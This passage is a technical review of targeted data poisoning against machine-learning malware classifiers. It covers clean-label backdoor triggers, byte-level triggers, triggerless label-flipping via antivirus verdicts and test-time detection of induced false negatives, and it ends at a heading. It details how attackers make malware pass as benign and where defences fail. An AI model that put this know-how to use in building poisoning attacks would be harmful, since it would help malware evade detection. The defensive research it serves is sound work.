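# Test-time detection of malware that a poisoned classifier passes as benign

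## Learned malware classifiers and targeted poisoning

Antivirus products rely in part on machine-learning models to judge whether a file is safe to run. Such a model learns from a large collection of files labeled "malicious" or "benign" and then scores new files. Anyone who can add files to the collection can influence what the model learns. In targeted poisoning, an attacker uses that influence to make the model pass chosen malware as benign while leaving its verdicts on other files nearly unchanged.

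Test-time detection is one defence against targeted poisoning. The defender keeps the trained model, poisoned or not, and checks every file that the model passes as benign for signs that poisoning produced the verdict. A file that fails this second check goes into quarantine, where analysts or slower tools can examine it before it runs. Whether such signs exist depends on how the poisoning works, particularly on whether the attacker must add something to the malware.

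### From a file to a verdict

A learned malware classifier usually works by static analysis, in which software examines a file without running it and converts it into a feature vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. For a Windows program, the features can include the operating-system functions it imports, the file's size, timestamp and number of sections, and the count of each byte value. For an Android app, they can include the permissions it requests, the hardware it needs and the network addresses in its code.

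This research repeatedly uses two public datasets, EMBER and Drebin. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes EMBER as holding vectors of 2,351 numbers for 1.1 million Windows programs. Its labelled training set has 600,000 programs, half malicious and half benign, and its test set has another 200,000. Most of the numbers are hashed counts, made by sorting items such as text strings into a fixed number of buckets and counting the items in each. Drebin covers 5,560 malicious and 123,453 benign Android apps and describes each with more than 545,000 yes-or-no features, such as whether the app requests a particular permission.

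The classifier turns the vector into a score. EMBER comes with a ready-made model built with LightGBM, a program that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Researchers also train neural networks on the same vectors. Some networks, such as MalConv, take the file's raw bytes as input instead of hand-made features. All of these classifiers compare the score with a threshold to reach a verdict, and a stricter threshold raises fewer false alarms but misses more malware. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier on Drebin-style features of about 40,000 apps. It caught 92% of the malware when the threshold was set to flag 1% of benign apps, and 60% when it was set to flag 0.1%.

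A malware classifier can pass malware as benign or flag a benign file as malware. The table below gives separate counts for these two errors, calculated from the error rates that Severi and colleagues report for LightGBM on the EMBER test set after training on clean data.

| | Classifier flags the file | Classifier passes the file |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 malicious files | 98,330 | 1,670 false negatives |
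| 100,000 benign files | 1,120 false positives | 98,880 |

A false negative is malware that the classifier passes, and a false positive is a benign file that it flags. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (Kozák and Jureček, 2025) gives the standard ratios. The detection rate is the share of malware that the classifier catches, here 98,330 out of 100,000, or 98.3%. The false-alarm rate, which the paper calls the false positive rate, is the share of benign files that the classifier flags, here 1.1%. For a test-time detector, the detection rate is instead the share of poisoning-induced misses that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of benign files that it also flags.

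### How an attacker's files reach the training set

Malware and ordinary software both change over time, so a classifier gets worse without updates. Vendors therefore keep collecting new files and retraining, or they fine-tune the existing model on the new files, which is the setting of *RAMP* (Xin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Severi and colleagues estimate that vendors need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files. They single out benign software as hard to cover because there are so many custom programs, old versions and unusual compilers.

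No vendor can gather all that data alone, so many draw on public platforms such as VirusTotal, a website that runs each uploaded file through more than 70 antivirus engines and keeps a copy. Dataset builders then treat the engines' verdicts as the truth, typically labeling a file malicious if the number of engines that flag it passes some threshold. EMBER's threshold for malicious files was 40 engines. Anyone can upload a file, including an attacker, but an attacker can't directly set its label. Much of the work in this field is about finding ways to operate within that limit or get around it.

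Planting files is harder in some datasets than in others. Lan and colleagues point out that dataset builders often take benign Android apps from the Google Play Store and benign Windows programs from moderated package collections. An attacker who wants to plant benign files there would first have to get them past those sources' checks. None of the experiments described below involved a vendor's live system. The researchers poisoned training sets that they had assembled themselves, and assumed that an attacker's files would get into a training set.

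### What the attacker can aim at

The crudest aim of poisoning is to make the whole model less accurate. Lan and colleagues simulated this by labeling 3,287 benign apps, about a tenth of the training set, as malicious. At a 1% false-alarm rate, their linear classifier's detection rate fell from 92% to 75%. Kozák and Jureček found a much smaller effect when they replaced 10% of a small training set with files altered to fool classifiers. The detection rate was 62.4% before poisoning and between 59.6% and 63.8% after, depending on how they had altered the files, so some poisoned models did slightly better than the clean one. A drop as large as the one Lan and colleagues measured shows up on any trustworthy test set, which gives the vendor a reason not to ship the model.

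Targeted poisoning avoids that, since it leaves the table of counts almost unchanged. The target may be a malware family, a group of related programs. Kozák and Jureček describe a 2019 experiment of this type by Sasaki and colleagues on logistic regression, a simple statistical model. With 15% of the training data poisoned, which is a large share for an attacker to control, the model missed more than 80% of the chosen type of malware but classified other malware and benign files about as before.

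Most later work concerns backdoor attacks, in which the attacker places a pattern, called a trigger, in training files and later in malware. The poisoned model learns to treat the trigger as a sign of a benign file, so the attacker can reuse it on many pieces of malware. The remaining possibility is to target one particular file, which the model then passes without a trigger or any other change to the file.

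Poisoning attacks also differ in how the inserted files are labelled. In clean-label poisoning, every inserted file has the correct label, because the attacker submits harmless programs and the engines label them benign. This suits an attacker who has no control over labelling, but it is harder to carry out. Xin and colleagues explain that a harmless program's other features already mark it as benign, so training does little to make the model rely on the trigger.

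### A trigger in benign files

Severi and colleagues built the clean-label attack that most later papers start from. The attacker adds benign files with a certain combination of feature values to the training set. The classifier learns to associate that combination with the benign class, so malware altered to have the same combination is more likely to pass as benign. Severi and colleagues chose the combination using SHAP, which splits a model's score into contributions from individual features and so shows which features strongly influence the verdict.

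They measured success only on malware that the model had caught when trained on clean data, so every miss in that group is an induced false negative, one caused by the poisoning alone. The next table gives the share of triggered malware that LightGBM still caught on EMBER, averaged over five runs. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack. In these runs, the attacker could set any feature to any value found in benign files.

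| Training data poisoned | 4-feature trigger | 8-feature trigger | 16-feature trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 65.9% | 30.9% | 2.5% |
| 0.5% | 55.9% | 10.1% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 40.3% | 2.8% | 0.02% |
| 2% | 20.1% | 0.04% | 0.01% |

A 1% poisoning rate is 6,000 files out of 600,000, and the trigger uses only eight of 2,351 features. Accuracy on the ordinary test set stayed between 98.59% and 98.64% in all twelve settings, compared with about 98.6% for the clean model, so a vendor checking the usual figures would not have noticed the poisoning.

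A neural network trained on the same data resisted the attack better. At 1% poisoning, it still caught 37% of the malware carrying a 16-feature trigger of the same design, and the attacker needed 128 features to reduce that to 1.7%. Adding more poisoned files did not reliably help the attacker. With the 16-feature trigger, the share of malware caught rose from 21% at 0.5% poisoning to 54% at 2%, whereas LightGBM caught less as poisoning increased.

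These are laboratory numbers. A real attacker has to produce working files, which limits the features they can set. Hashed features are nearly impossible to set at will, and many of the others depend on each other. Discarding those left Severi and colleagues with 17 features they could set across arbitrary Windows programs, and the attack became much weaker. At 1% poisoning, LightGBM caught 45% of the triggered malware when the attacker could only query the model, and 55% when the attacker had planned the trigger on a different model. An attacker who also had only a fifth of the training data and chose a less conspicuous trigger lowered the share caught by about 11 percentage points at 1% poisoning and about 40 at 4%.

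Adding the trigger also broke some files. The researchers tried to add each model's trigger to 100 malicious programs and ran the results in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records behaviour. With the LightGBM trigger, 47 programs were successfully altered and still visibly malicious, compared with 44 for the neural network's trigger. Every benign program that was successfully altered was still judged benign. An attacker who writes new malware around the trigger would presumably succeed more often than one who adds it to existing malware.

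Results for other file types were in the same range. For Drebin, the attack only added entries to an app's lists of permissions and hardware components, which does not affect how the app works. With a 30-feature trigger and 2% poisoning, a linear classifier caught 43% of the triggered apps. On a set of 10,000 PDF files with 1.5% poisoning, a classifier caught 21% of the triggered files.

The defences tested all filter the training data before the model learns from it, and their success depended on how the attacker chose the trigger. Some triggers combined values that rarely occur together in real programs. An isolation forest, an algorithm that looks for data points that are easy to separate from the rest, found all 6,000 poisoned files with such triggers when it used only the 32 most important features, but about 1% of them when it used the full vectors. The 32-feature filter also removed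 roughly 11,000 clean benign files, and the retrained LightGBM model caught 99% of the triggered malware. Other triggers copied combinations that are already common in benign software, and the isolation forest found only 204 of the 6,000 files poisoned this way. These triggers were less effective at hiding malware, however. Under the 17-feature restriction, LightGBM still caught 83% of the malware that carried them, compared with 56% to 59% for triggers that used rare combinations.

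So in 2020, the only attacks a good filter could not remove were weak. Among other trigger attacks, Wood's works through a program's imports, Shapira and colleagues target individual malware files, and Jigsaw Puzzle, from 2023, tries to make the trigger work only for the attacker's own malware.

### Triggers in raw bytes

Xin and colleagues, writing in September 2026, address the weakness of clean-label poisoning, which is that a model may not need the trigger to classify a plainly benign program as benign. The attacker first alters the program so that the model scores it as suspicious, while keeping it harmless and its label benign. During fine-tuning, the model must then fit a benign label to a malicious-looking file, and the easiest feature to use is the trigger, which all the inserted files share. The attacker needs to see the model's scores before the update, but not its internals.

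The researchers tested the method on MalConv and a later variant, MalConvGCG, using 40,000 Windows programs. At 1% poisoning (320 files), a trigger alone got 5% of malware past MalConv. The researchers claim success above 90% for the full method at that rate, but their own averages over five random seeds are 73% for one version and 65% for the other. The standard deviations are about 20 points, so the attack works well on some training runs and poorly on others. MalConvGCG was far more resistant, and the attack succeeded only around 14% of the time. Combining the method with a trigger from an earlier attack raised success on MalConvGCG above 99%, although that trigger alone had already reached 65%.

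VirusTotal scans of a sample of the inserted files supported their labels. Only 1% of the sampled files were flagged by five or more engines, a common threshold for calling a file malicious. Whether the altered programs still run is less certain, because the researchers checked only that the files had a valid structure and relied on the design of the alterations to keep the programs working.

Three defences did little against the attack. STRIP, the only one that runs at test time, blends a suspect input with material from clean ones and checks whether the verdict stays the same. For programs, the researchers appended benign content to the end of the file. At a setting that would reject 5% of clean files, STRIP let through every triggered file. Fine-Pruning, which removes neurons that clean files seldom activate and then retrains briefly, lowered the attack's success rate on MalConv from 95%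 to 89%. Anti-Backdoor Learning tries to isolate poisoned files during training, on the theory that a model learns them unusually fast. On MalConv it isolated none of the 320 poisoned files, and the model's accuracy on clean files fell to 56%. On MalConvGCG it cut the attack's success rate to zero, but only by leaving a model with 50% accuracy, no better than chance. These tests used a MalConv run in which the attack had succeeded 95% of the time, well above the five-seed average, so the defences remain untested on runs where the attack was weaker.

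### One file and no trigger

Triggerless poisoning predates the attack by Severi and colleagues. They cite StingRay, which Suciu and colleagues published in 2018 with a framework for describing what a poisoning attacker knows and controls. Severi and colleagues class StingRay with attacks that make a model misclassify one chosen instance, and describe it as a method for several kinds of model. A triggerless attacker doesn't have to alter the malware but needs new poison for each target.

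Without a trigger, the inserted files must resemble the target so closely that what the model learns about them extends to it. When the target is malware, it is hard to get such files labeled benign, because near-copies of a malicious program are also malicious and the engines will label them that way unless the attacker can change their verdicts. Two recent papers present attacks that change the engines' verdicts, in opposite directions.

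Lan and colleagues make benign apps look malicious by hiding a tiny fragment of known malware in a part of the app that antivirus engines scan but common feature extractors ignore. The fragment changes the app's label without making the app harmful or changing its feature vector. VirusTotal reported all 160 apps that they uploaded as malicious, with an average of 13 of 62 engines flagging each one. No engine flagged any of the 20,284 apps that they repackaged without the fragment.

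They then simulated an attack on one target, the TikTok app, by adding near-copies of it to the training data, labeled as malicious. With five copies, 0.015% of the training set, a linear classifier and a tree-based one flagged the real app in all ten repetitions at a 1% false-alarm rate, and a neural network flagged it in eight. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, however, the linear classifier never flagged the app, even after a thousand copies. The attack causes a false positive, which hurts the app's maker but lets no malware in. It is still relevant to malware that passes as benign, because it shows how few files can change a classifier's verdict on a single target.

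Deep k-NN, the defence tested, discards training files whose nearest neighbours carry a different label. It failed because the poisoned copies are each other's nearest neighbours and all carry the same label. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the attack still succeeded in at least nine of ten repetitions. For one type of feature, the filter also cut the detection rate of an unpoisoned model from 67% to 18.5% at the strict threshold.

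*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a poisoning attack that makes a classifier pass malware as benign. Antivirus engines often recognise a malicious file by a few specific bytes, whereas a learned classifier uses more of the file. Changing those few bytes can switch an engine's verdict to "benign" while barely affecting how the classifier represents the file. Across 13 engines, tested one at a time, the attack reversed the verdict on 91% of malware on average. The inserted files are malware labelled benign, so this is not clean-label poisoning, even though the engines supply the labels and the attacker never edits them.

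The study targeted 30 malicious and 30 benign programs and trained eight classifiers that between them used hand-crafted statistics, raw bytes, program structure, instruction sequences, call graphs and images. A file counted as benign only if all 13 engines agreed. With 100 inserted files per target, or 0.06% of the training data for each target, the classifiers passed 97% of the malicious targets on average. With five files per target, they still passed 54%. Across all 60 targets, inserting 100 files each poisoned 3.7% of the training data, yet F1, a combined measure of missed malware and false alarms, fell by no more than 0.15 percentage points on average. The target files were not modified, so a test-time detector that looks for an added pattern would find nothing in them.

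The six defences in the study all operate at training time. Most remove suspicious training files, and one trains several models on separate portions of the data and combines their votes. With the best defence, the classifiers still misjudged 82% of the targets on average.

The weak point of the result is the labelling. When Yang and colleagues sent 30 of their altered malware files to VirusTotal, the average number of engines flagging each file fell from 52 to 29. No one would label a file with 29 detections as benign in a training set, so they have shown the attack against a label source of 13 engines but not against the full service. They think altering more bytes would close the gap, and it might. Because an average of 52 engines recognise the original files, a product that runs ordinary signatures beside its learned model would probably stop most of these targets anyway. The attack would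 matter more for malware that signature databases do not yet cover.

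## Induced false negatives and the case for catching them at test time

A false negative is induced if poisoning caused it, meaning that a clean model would have caught the malware. The clean model is trained in the same way on the same data, but without the attacker's files.

In symbols, let 1 stand for malicious and 0 for benign. Let f be the poisoned classifier, f_c its clean counterpart and y(x) the true class of a file x. Then x is an induced false negative when

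y(x) = 1, f(x) = 0 and f_c(x) = 1.

Severi and colleagues define the attacker's goal with the same comparison between a poisoned and a clean model.

A researcher can train a clean model and a poisoned one and compare them, but a company that uses the classifier can't, because it doesn't know which training files came from an attacker, or whether any did. If it could train the clean model, it would use that one instead. A test-time detector therefore has to rely on a proxy, a measurable property that tends to accompany induced false negatives. It might be unusual activations (the outputs of a neural network's internal neurons), a resemblance to known malware, a large distance from ordinary benign files, or a verdict that changes when the file is altered slightly or a second model classifies it. Any of these can also occur in a file whose verdict wasn't affected by poisoning.

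Even in a laboratory, a poisoned model and a clean one may disagree about a file by chance. Training a neural network involves randomness, so two networks trained on identical clean data will disagree about some borderline files. It takes repeated training runs to tell whether poisoning caused a disagreement.

### Cases that test the definition

Some malware gets past the clean model too. On EMBER, the clean neural network missed 1.11% of it. Those files remain ordinary false negatives after poisoning. Flagging them at test time is useful, but they shouldn't count toward the detector's detection rate.

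Malware altered only at test time to evade an unpoisoned classifier falls outside the definition for the same reason. This case can be hard to separate from poisoning because adding a trigger also alters the file at test time. Attackers often build triggers from the feature values that most strongly suggest a benign file, and such a trigger may fool a clean model.

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *PBP*, encountered this while testing a method for repairing poisoned malware classifiers. They tested it against the trigger attack of Severi and colleagues on EMBER and against Jigsaw Puzzle, which protects a single malware family, on Android apps. The last column of the table is derived from the other two.

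| Attack | Triggered malware passed by the clean model | Passed by the poisoned model | Passed because of poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any malware, EMBER | almost 90% | 99% | about 10% |
| One family, Android | 0.01% | 83% to 99.9% | nearly all of it |

Thus only about ten percentage points of a 99% attack success rate on EMBER are induced false negatives. Ho, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Data Sanitization Approach to Mitigate Clean-Label Attacks Against Malware Detection Systems*, found an even smaller gap, with 3.42% of the triggered malware caught by poisoned classifiers and 3.57% caught in a test without poisoning. The same thing happens in network security, where Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, describe a network traffic trigger that fools an unpoisoned neural network. They put that trigger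 outside the scope of their defence.

These findings cast some doubt on Severi and colleagues' 2020 figures, which cover only malware that the clean model had caught. If they ran the clean model before adding the trigger, then some of the misses would have happened without poisoning, because the trigger alone caused them. A study of test-time detection should run the clean model on the exact file that the poisoned model passed.

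A harmless file can also carry the trigger. Poisoning may change its verdict, but it can't be a false negative because it isn't malware. In the 2020 experiments, a clean neural network often failed almost completely to recognise benign programs as benign once they carried a trigger made of rare feature combinations. A poisoned network that passes such a program avoids the clean network's mistake, but a detector that reacts to the trigger will still raise a false alarm. Many harmless files may carry a trigger, since triggers of up to 32 features copied from common combinations already matched hundreds or thousands of real programs in EMBER.

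People disagree about whether some kinds of software are malicious, such as aggressive adware or a remote-control tool that both administrators and thieves use. Whether passing such a program counts as a false negative depends on how many antivirus engines the dataset builders required to label a file malicious. A program with ten detections is malicious under a five-engine rule but not under EMBER's 40-engine rule, so detection rates from datasets with different rules aren't strictly comparable.

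### Pass, score and quarantine

The defence adds one step after the classifier. For every file with f(x) = 0, the detector computes a score s(x), where a higher score means stronger signs of an induced verdict. It then compares the score with a threshold t:

- if f(x) = 1, the system blocks the file, as before;
- if f(x) = 0 and s(x) > t, the file goes into quarantine;
- if f(x) = 0 and s(x) ≤ t, the file may run.

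This arrangement can't make the system miss more malware, because the detector never releases a file that the classifier blocked. For the same reason it can't correct any of the classifier's false alarms. It can only add to them. Suppose the classifier passes M malicious and B benign files and wrongly flags A benign ones. If the detector flags a share d of the passed malware and a share a of the passed benign files, the combined system ends up with

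missed malware = M(1 − d) and false alarms = A + aB.

Lowering t can raise d and a but never lowers either. Unless the score separates the two groups perfectly, the defender must accept more false alarms to get fewer misses. Of the 100,000 benign files in the earlier example, LightGBM wrongly flagged 1,120. A detector that flags 1% of the remaining 98,880 would add about 989 false alarms, nearly doubling the total, even if no one had poisoned the model.

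### Cleaning, inspection and repair

A defender can also step in earlier, by cleaning the training set, inspecting the finished model or repairing it.

Much research has gone into cleaning poisoned training data. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) mentions methods based on clustering, dimensionality reduction and disagreement among several models. Severi and colleagues (2024) assume that the poison in a clean-label attack sits among the files labelled benign and forms small groups, since all of it shares a trigger. They reduce each file to its 16 most important features and cluster the benign-labelled files. They treat the largest cluster as clean and train a model on that cluster plus the malware. They then add the clusters that this model already predicts well, retrain, and repeat. Poisoned clusters tend to come last, because a model that hasn't learned the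 trigger predicts them badly. The model's predictions on these clusters also improve by an unusually large amount once it trains on them, and the defender can discard clusters that behave this way.

Severi and colleagues tested this with LightGBM on a tenth of EMBER, or 60,000 files. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over two runs.

| Training data poisoned | Rare-value trigger, no defence | After cleaning | Common-value trigger, no defence | After cleaning |
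|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 24.5% | 5.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 34.3% | 6.5% | 9.1% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 59.4% | 6.4% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| 4% | 98.7% | 7.0% | 49.0% | 1.5% |

The cleaned models wrongly flagged 2.0% to 2.4% of benign files, which is a lot for a security product. A less drastic variant kept the suspicious files but overwrote their most important features with values from files judged clean. It lowered the false alarm rate to 1.65% to 1.84%, but with common-value triggers it made the attack stronger at every poisoning rate tested. At 1% poisoning, attack success rose from 9% to 36%.

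Inspection checks whether a finished model contains a backdoor. MNTD, for example, trains thousands of clean and poisoned models, then trains a classifier to tell them apart. Researchers usually report its performance as AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Nguyen and colleagues report an AUC of up to 0.919 for MNTD against the attack by Severi and colleagues, and their conference slides, *PBP* (2025), give 0.960 for a conventional backdoor. Against Jigsaw Puzzle, MNTD's AUC stays below 0.557. Even a correct result applies to the whole model, so it does not help the defender decide which files to quarantine.

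Repair changes the model so that the trigger stops working. PBP, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, does this for neural networks in two stages. The defender first trains a new network on clean files while pushing the average and spread of each layer's activations towards those of the poisoned network, and treats the parts that change most during this training as suspect. The defender then adds random noise to the poisoned network and fine-tunes it on clean files, reversing the updates to the suspect parts on every other step to push them away from fitting those files.

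On EMBER, PBP cut the share of triggered malware that got through from about 99% to 15–18%, while five other fine-tuning methods left it at 99% or more. Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 96.5%, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to the repaired model flagging benign files as malware. A clean model passed almost 90% of the same triggered malware, so PBP made the classifier stricter than a clean one, which probably explains some of the false alarms. On the Android data, the attack success rate fell from 83–99.9% to 1–13%, and accuracy fell by a little under two points. Another 20 rounds of ordinary training recovered 0.7 to 1.4 of those points.

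What a defender has mostly determines which of these they can use. Cleaning requires the full training set and the ability to retrain the model. A hospital that buys a finished classifier has neither, but it might be able to repair the model or put a detector behind it. Repair needs access to the model's internals and some files that are known to be clean. PBP used a clean set a tenth the size of the training data in most of the experiments, although about 1% was enough in the Android tests. PBP works only on neural networks, so it can't repair a LightGBM model. A test-time detector can in principle sit behind any classifier, provided its score doesn't depend on the classifier's internals. But it leaves the poisoned model unchanged, so it has to succeed again on every file the attacker sends. If a detector caught 95% of induced false negatives and an attacker sent 20 files that it judged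 independently, at least one would get through about 64% of the time. The detector would probably catch or miss variants of the same malware together, so the real figure could be much lower or much higher.

### The argument for waiting

The case for test-time detection can be written as four premises.

1. The poisoned training files may be too few or too ordinary to find.
2. To gain anything, the attacker must eventually submit the malware.
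3. That malware still differs from benign files in some way the defender can measure.
4. The defender knows enough about normal benign files to recognise the difference.

Poisoned training files are known to be hard to find for some attacks. When the triggers in a 2020 attack copied common feature values, a filter based on clustering found 1,607 of the 6,000 poisoned files in LightGBM's training data but also removed 115,282 clean benign files. Another filter, which looks for the direction in which the data varies most, found 328 poisoned files and removed 45,000 clean ones. The changes can also be small. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a Jigsaw Puzzle attack that poisons 0.5% of the training data with a trigger of 64 features out of 10,000.

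Better cleaning has weakened this premise, at least for trigger attacks. The 2024 method kept the success rates of both kinds of EMBER trigger at or below 7%. Ho and colleagues had already raised the share of triggered malware caught to 93.2% with Nested Training, which compares several models trained on different subsets of the data. Neither result is much evidence about triggerless poisoning, for which Yang and colleagues often needed only a handful of files per target, so the premise looks strongest there. Severi and colleagues also concede that an attacker could mix unimportant features into the trigger so that the poisoned files no longer cluster together, though the attack would then probably work less often.

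The second premise is close to a truism, since a poisoned classifier makes no difference to malware that never reaches it. But it means that a test-time detector can act only once the malware arrives, whereas cleaning can stop an attack months before the malware exists. If the file runs before the detector finishes, the damage is done. Static classifiers judge files before they run, so quarantine can still prevent harm. A caught file is also evidence that the model may be poisoned, and analysts can use it to search the training data for similar files. However, the detector may have only one file to examine, while a cleaning method can find an odd pattern shared by 600 files.

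Malware has to contain something that does the harm, so it must differ somewhere from harmless software, but a detector may not be able to measure that difference. If the detector works from the classifier's feature vector, and a malicious and a benign file have the same vector, no score computed from that vector can separate them. Nguyen and colleagues found a promising sign inside the network. In a clean model, certain neurons responded similarly to malware with and without the trigger, while in the poisoned model their activations shifted markedly. However, they picked out those neurons using triggered malware, which a defender wouldn't have. They also compared triggered malware with other malware, whereas a test-time detector has to tell it apart from benign files. An attacker who knows the detector may also try to remove the difference.

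The fourth premise is the one most often assumed without argument. Many detectors learn what normal files look like from the benign files in the training set, which is where the poison is. Severi and colleagues cite 2017 theoretical work by Steinhardt and colleagues on filters that remove outliers. These filters work very well if the defender somehow knows the true average of each class, but badly if the defender estimates the averages from the poisoned data. Researchers have begun to test the problem on malware. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) includes attacks on a classifier combined with a drift detector, which flags files unlike those seen in training. In some of these attacks, the drift detector has also learned from poisoned data.

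Triggerless poisoning, which defeated the Deep k-NN filter, should also defeat detectors that compare a file with its nearest neighbours, because those neighbours would be poisoned files labelled benign. A separate set of verified benign files would solve this, but Severi and colleagues warn that checking security data takes expert analysts and costs far more than checking images or text. A test-time detector needs fewer such files than retraining the classifier would, and they can come from sources the attacker can't reach, such as a company's own software. But if they cover too little benign software, the detector will treat everything else as suspicious.

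## Unusual activations inside the network

In a neural network, each layer of neurons computes its activations from those of the previous layer. A final step combines the activations of the last of these layers, called the penultimate layer, into a single score for the file. Poisoning that gives the attacker's malware a benign score can still leave the malware's activations unlike those of benign files, and a detector can look for that mismatch.

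Wood tested this on malware in a 2021 doctoral thesis at Edith Cowan University. The thesis describes an attack that protects zero-day malware, which is too new for existing signatures to recognise. Wood started with malicious files that the model had classified correctly and added a random selection of the target file's imported functions to benign training data. A model trained on that data then classified the target as benign. The target's existing imports act as the trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to change the malware. The attack worked on decision trees and on multilayer perceptrons, which are neural networks where every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer, and it didn't make either type of model less effective overall.

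The defence examines the penultimate layer's activations for each file that the network classifies as benign, and quarantines the file if those activations fall outside the norm for benign files. The thesis abstract uses the term "activation weights", presumably meaning activations, since a trained network's weights are the same for every file.

Wood built the defence only for neural networks. It can't protect decision trees, which have no neurons, even though the attack works on them. This is a large gap, because LightGBM, a tree-based classifier, was easier to poison than a neural network on EMBER.

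### Two detection rates

In the thesis, the defence identified an average of 80% of the target files across the combined attacks. *Detection of induced false negatives in malware samples* (Wood and Johnstone, 2021) reports a higher figure, 94.07% of the successful attacks.

The two figures may have different denominators. Suppose an attacker tries to protect 100 malicious files and the poisoned network passes 85 of them. If the detector flags 80 of those 85, it has identified 80% of the targets but 94.1% of the successful attacks. The thesis figure may already leave out failed attacks, however. Averaging could also explain the gap, since an average over several attacks gives a small attack with poor results as much weight as a large one. A different network, dataset or threshold could explain it too.

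If 94.07% is a plain fraction, it comes from at least 118 successful attacks, because no smaller total gives that percentage after rounding. Neither public abstract gives a false-alarm rate, which is a more serious problem because a detector that quarantined every file would identify 100% of the attacks. The abstracts also omit the size of the network and the definition of the norm, both of which strongly affect how many benign files the detector quarantines.

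### One score, different activations

An invented example shows how a file can have a benign score but abnormal activations. Suppose the penultimate layer has two neurons with outputs a and b, and the network computes the score 2a − 3b. The network classifies a file as malicious if the score is positive and benign if it is negative. Neuron a responds to suspicious features. Neuron b responds to signs of ordinary software and, after poisoning, also to the trigger.

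| File | a | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average benign file | 0.5 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Ordinary malware | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Malware protected by poisoning | 2.5 | 2.4 | −2.2 |

By score alone, the protected malware looks slightly more benign than the average benign file. But suppose both neurons have a standard deviation of 0.2 among benign files, meaning their outputs typically vary by about that much. The protected malware is then 10 standard deviations from the benign average on neuron a and 7 on neuron b. The network still detects the suspicious features, but the trigger outweighs them.

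The final step hides this because it reduces two numbers to one. Raising a by 3 and b by 2 leaves the score unchanged, so files with very different activations can receive the same score. With 100 neurons, there are 99 independent directions in which the activations can change without affecting the score. Training optimizes the score and doesn't require all benign files to have similar activations. However, poisoned files won't necessarily have unusual activations, and some attackers deliberately make them look normal.

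Some evidence suggests that malware classifiers behave as in the example. Using a four-layer network trained on EMBER, Nguyen and colleagues found that a trigger shifts certain neurons' activations when the network is poisoned but hardly at all when it is clean. In each layer, they examined the 20% of neurons whose individual removal most weakened the backdoor. The shift grew from layer to layer, which makes the penultimate layer a sensible place to look for it. However, the trigger may shift a malicious file's activations so that they resemble those of benign files, in which case Wood's defence would flag nothing.

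Coull and Gardner (2019), in *Activation Analysis of a Byte-based Deep Neural Network for Malware Classification*, studied what neurons respond to in unpoisoned networks that read 102,400 bytes of each Windows program. The networks had learned to use imports, incorrect checksums and the Rich header, a block of data that Microsoft's linker adds to the programs it builds. Coull and Gardner concluded that good performance depended on detecting indicators of malware. This fits the role of neuron a, although they didn't test whether such neurons keep responding after poisoning. Their findings also suggest a source of false alarms, because a harmless program built with an uncommon compiler may produce uncommon activations.

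*PCAP-Backdoor*, a 2025 study of network traffic, applies the same idea to groups of inputs. It takes benign traffic and triggered attack traffic that a poisoned model has passed as benign, and sorts the last hidden layer's activations into two clusters. If the clusters are distinct, the model probably classifies the two groups as benign in different ways. But a clustering algorithm set to find two groups will always return two, so the defender still has to decide whether the split is real. The method also needs enough triggered inputs to form a cluster.

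### A norm learned from poisoned files

Wood and Johnstone's defence would be much easier to deploy because it doesn't need a trusted clean dataset. But without one, poisoned files may distort the defence's baseline for normal activations.

In the example, suppose that 5% of the files used to set the norm have exactly the same activations as the protected malware. They pull the average of neuron a from 0.5 to 0.6, and they stretch its standard deviation from 0.2 to about 0.48. The malware is now only about 4 standard deviations out instead of 10. In general, if a share p of the reference files sits at the target's position and the target was originally D standard deviations from the average, its new distance is

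D √((1 − p) / (1 + pD²)).

However large D is, the result stays below √((1 − p)/p). The table applies both formulas to neuron a.

| Share of reference files at the target's position | Target's distance | Largest distance any target could have |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 | no limit |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 31.6 |
| 1% | 7.0 | 9.9 |
| 2% | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| 5% | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 10% | 2.9 | 3.0 |

With 10% contamination, a rule that flags files more than three standard deviations out would never catch the target, however strange its activations were.

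Most of the attacks described so far use much less poison than that. In Severi and colleagues' 1% attack on EMBER, poisoned files make up about 2% of those labelled benign. Yang and colleagues' triggerless attack needs at most 0.06% of the training data per target. If half the training data is labelled benign, that much poison would reduce the target's distance only from 10 to about 9.4. So Wood and Johnstone's claim is plausible for small attacks if the malware's activations are unusual before poisoning.

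The calculation also understates how detectable the malware would be after clean-label poisoning. A harmless program with the trigger would activate neuron b strongly but not necessarily neuron a. Such files would distort the norm for b but not for a, so the malware would still be 10 standard deviations from the norm on a. Malware labelled benign, as in Yang and colleagues' attack, could have activations much closer to the target's and distort both norms.

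A real network also has many more than two neurons, so how the defender defines unusual activity matters even without poisoning. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons whose outputs are independent and normally distributed. Each neuron is more than three standard deviations from its mean for only 0.27% of benign files, but about 24% of benign files have at least one such neuron. A detector that quarantined files for a single unusual neuron would be unusable. Real neurons are correlated, which would lower the 24%, but many are also not normally distributed, which could raise it.

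One way around this is to count neurons with unusual activations, as *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) proposes for agents that learn by trial and error. The defender records each neuron's usual range in clean runs, counts how many neurons leave their range in a new run, and raises an alarm if there are too many. The method needs runs known to be free of triggers, the requirement Wood and Johnstone wanted to avoid.

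### Mahalanobis distance

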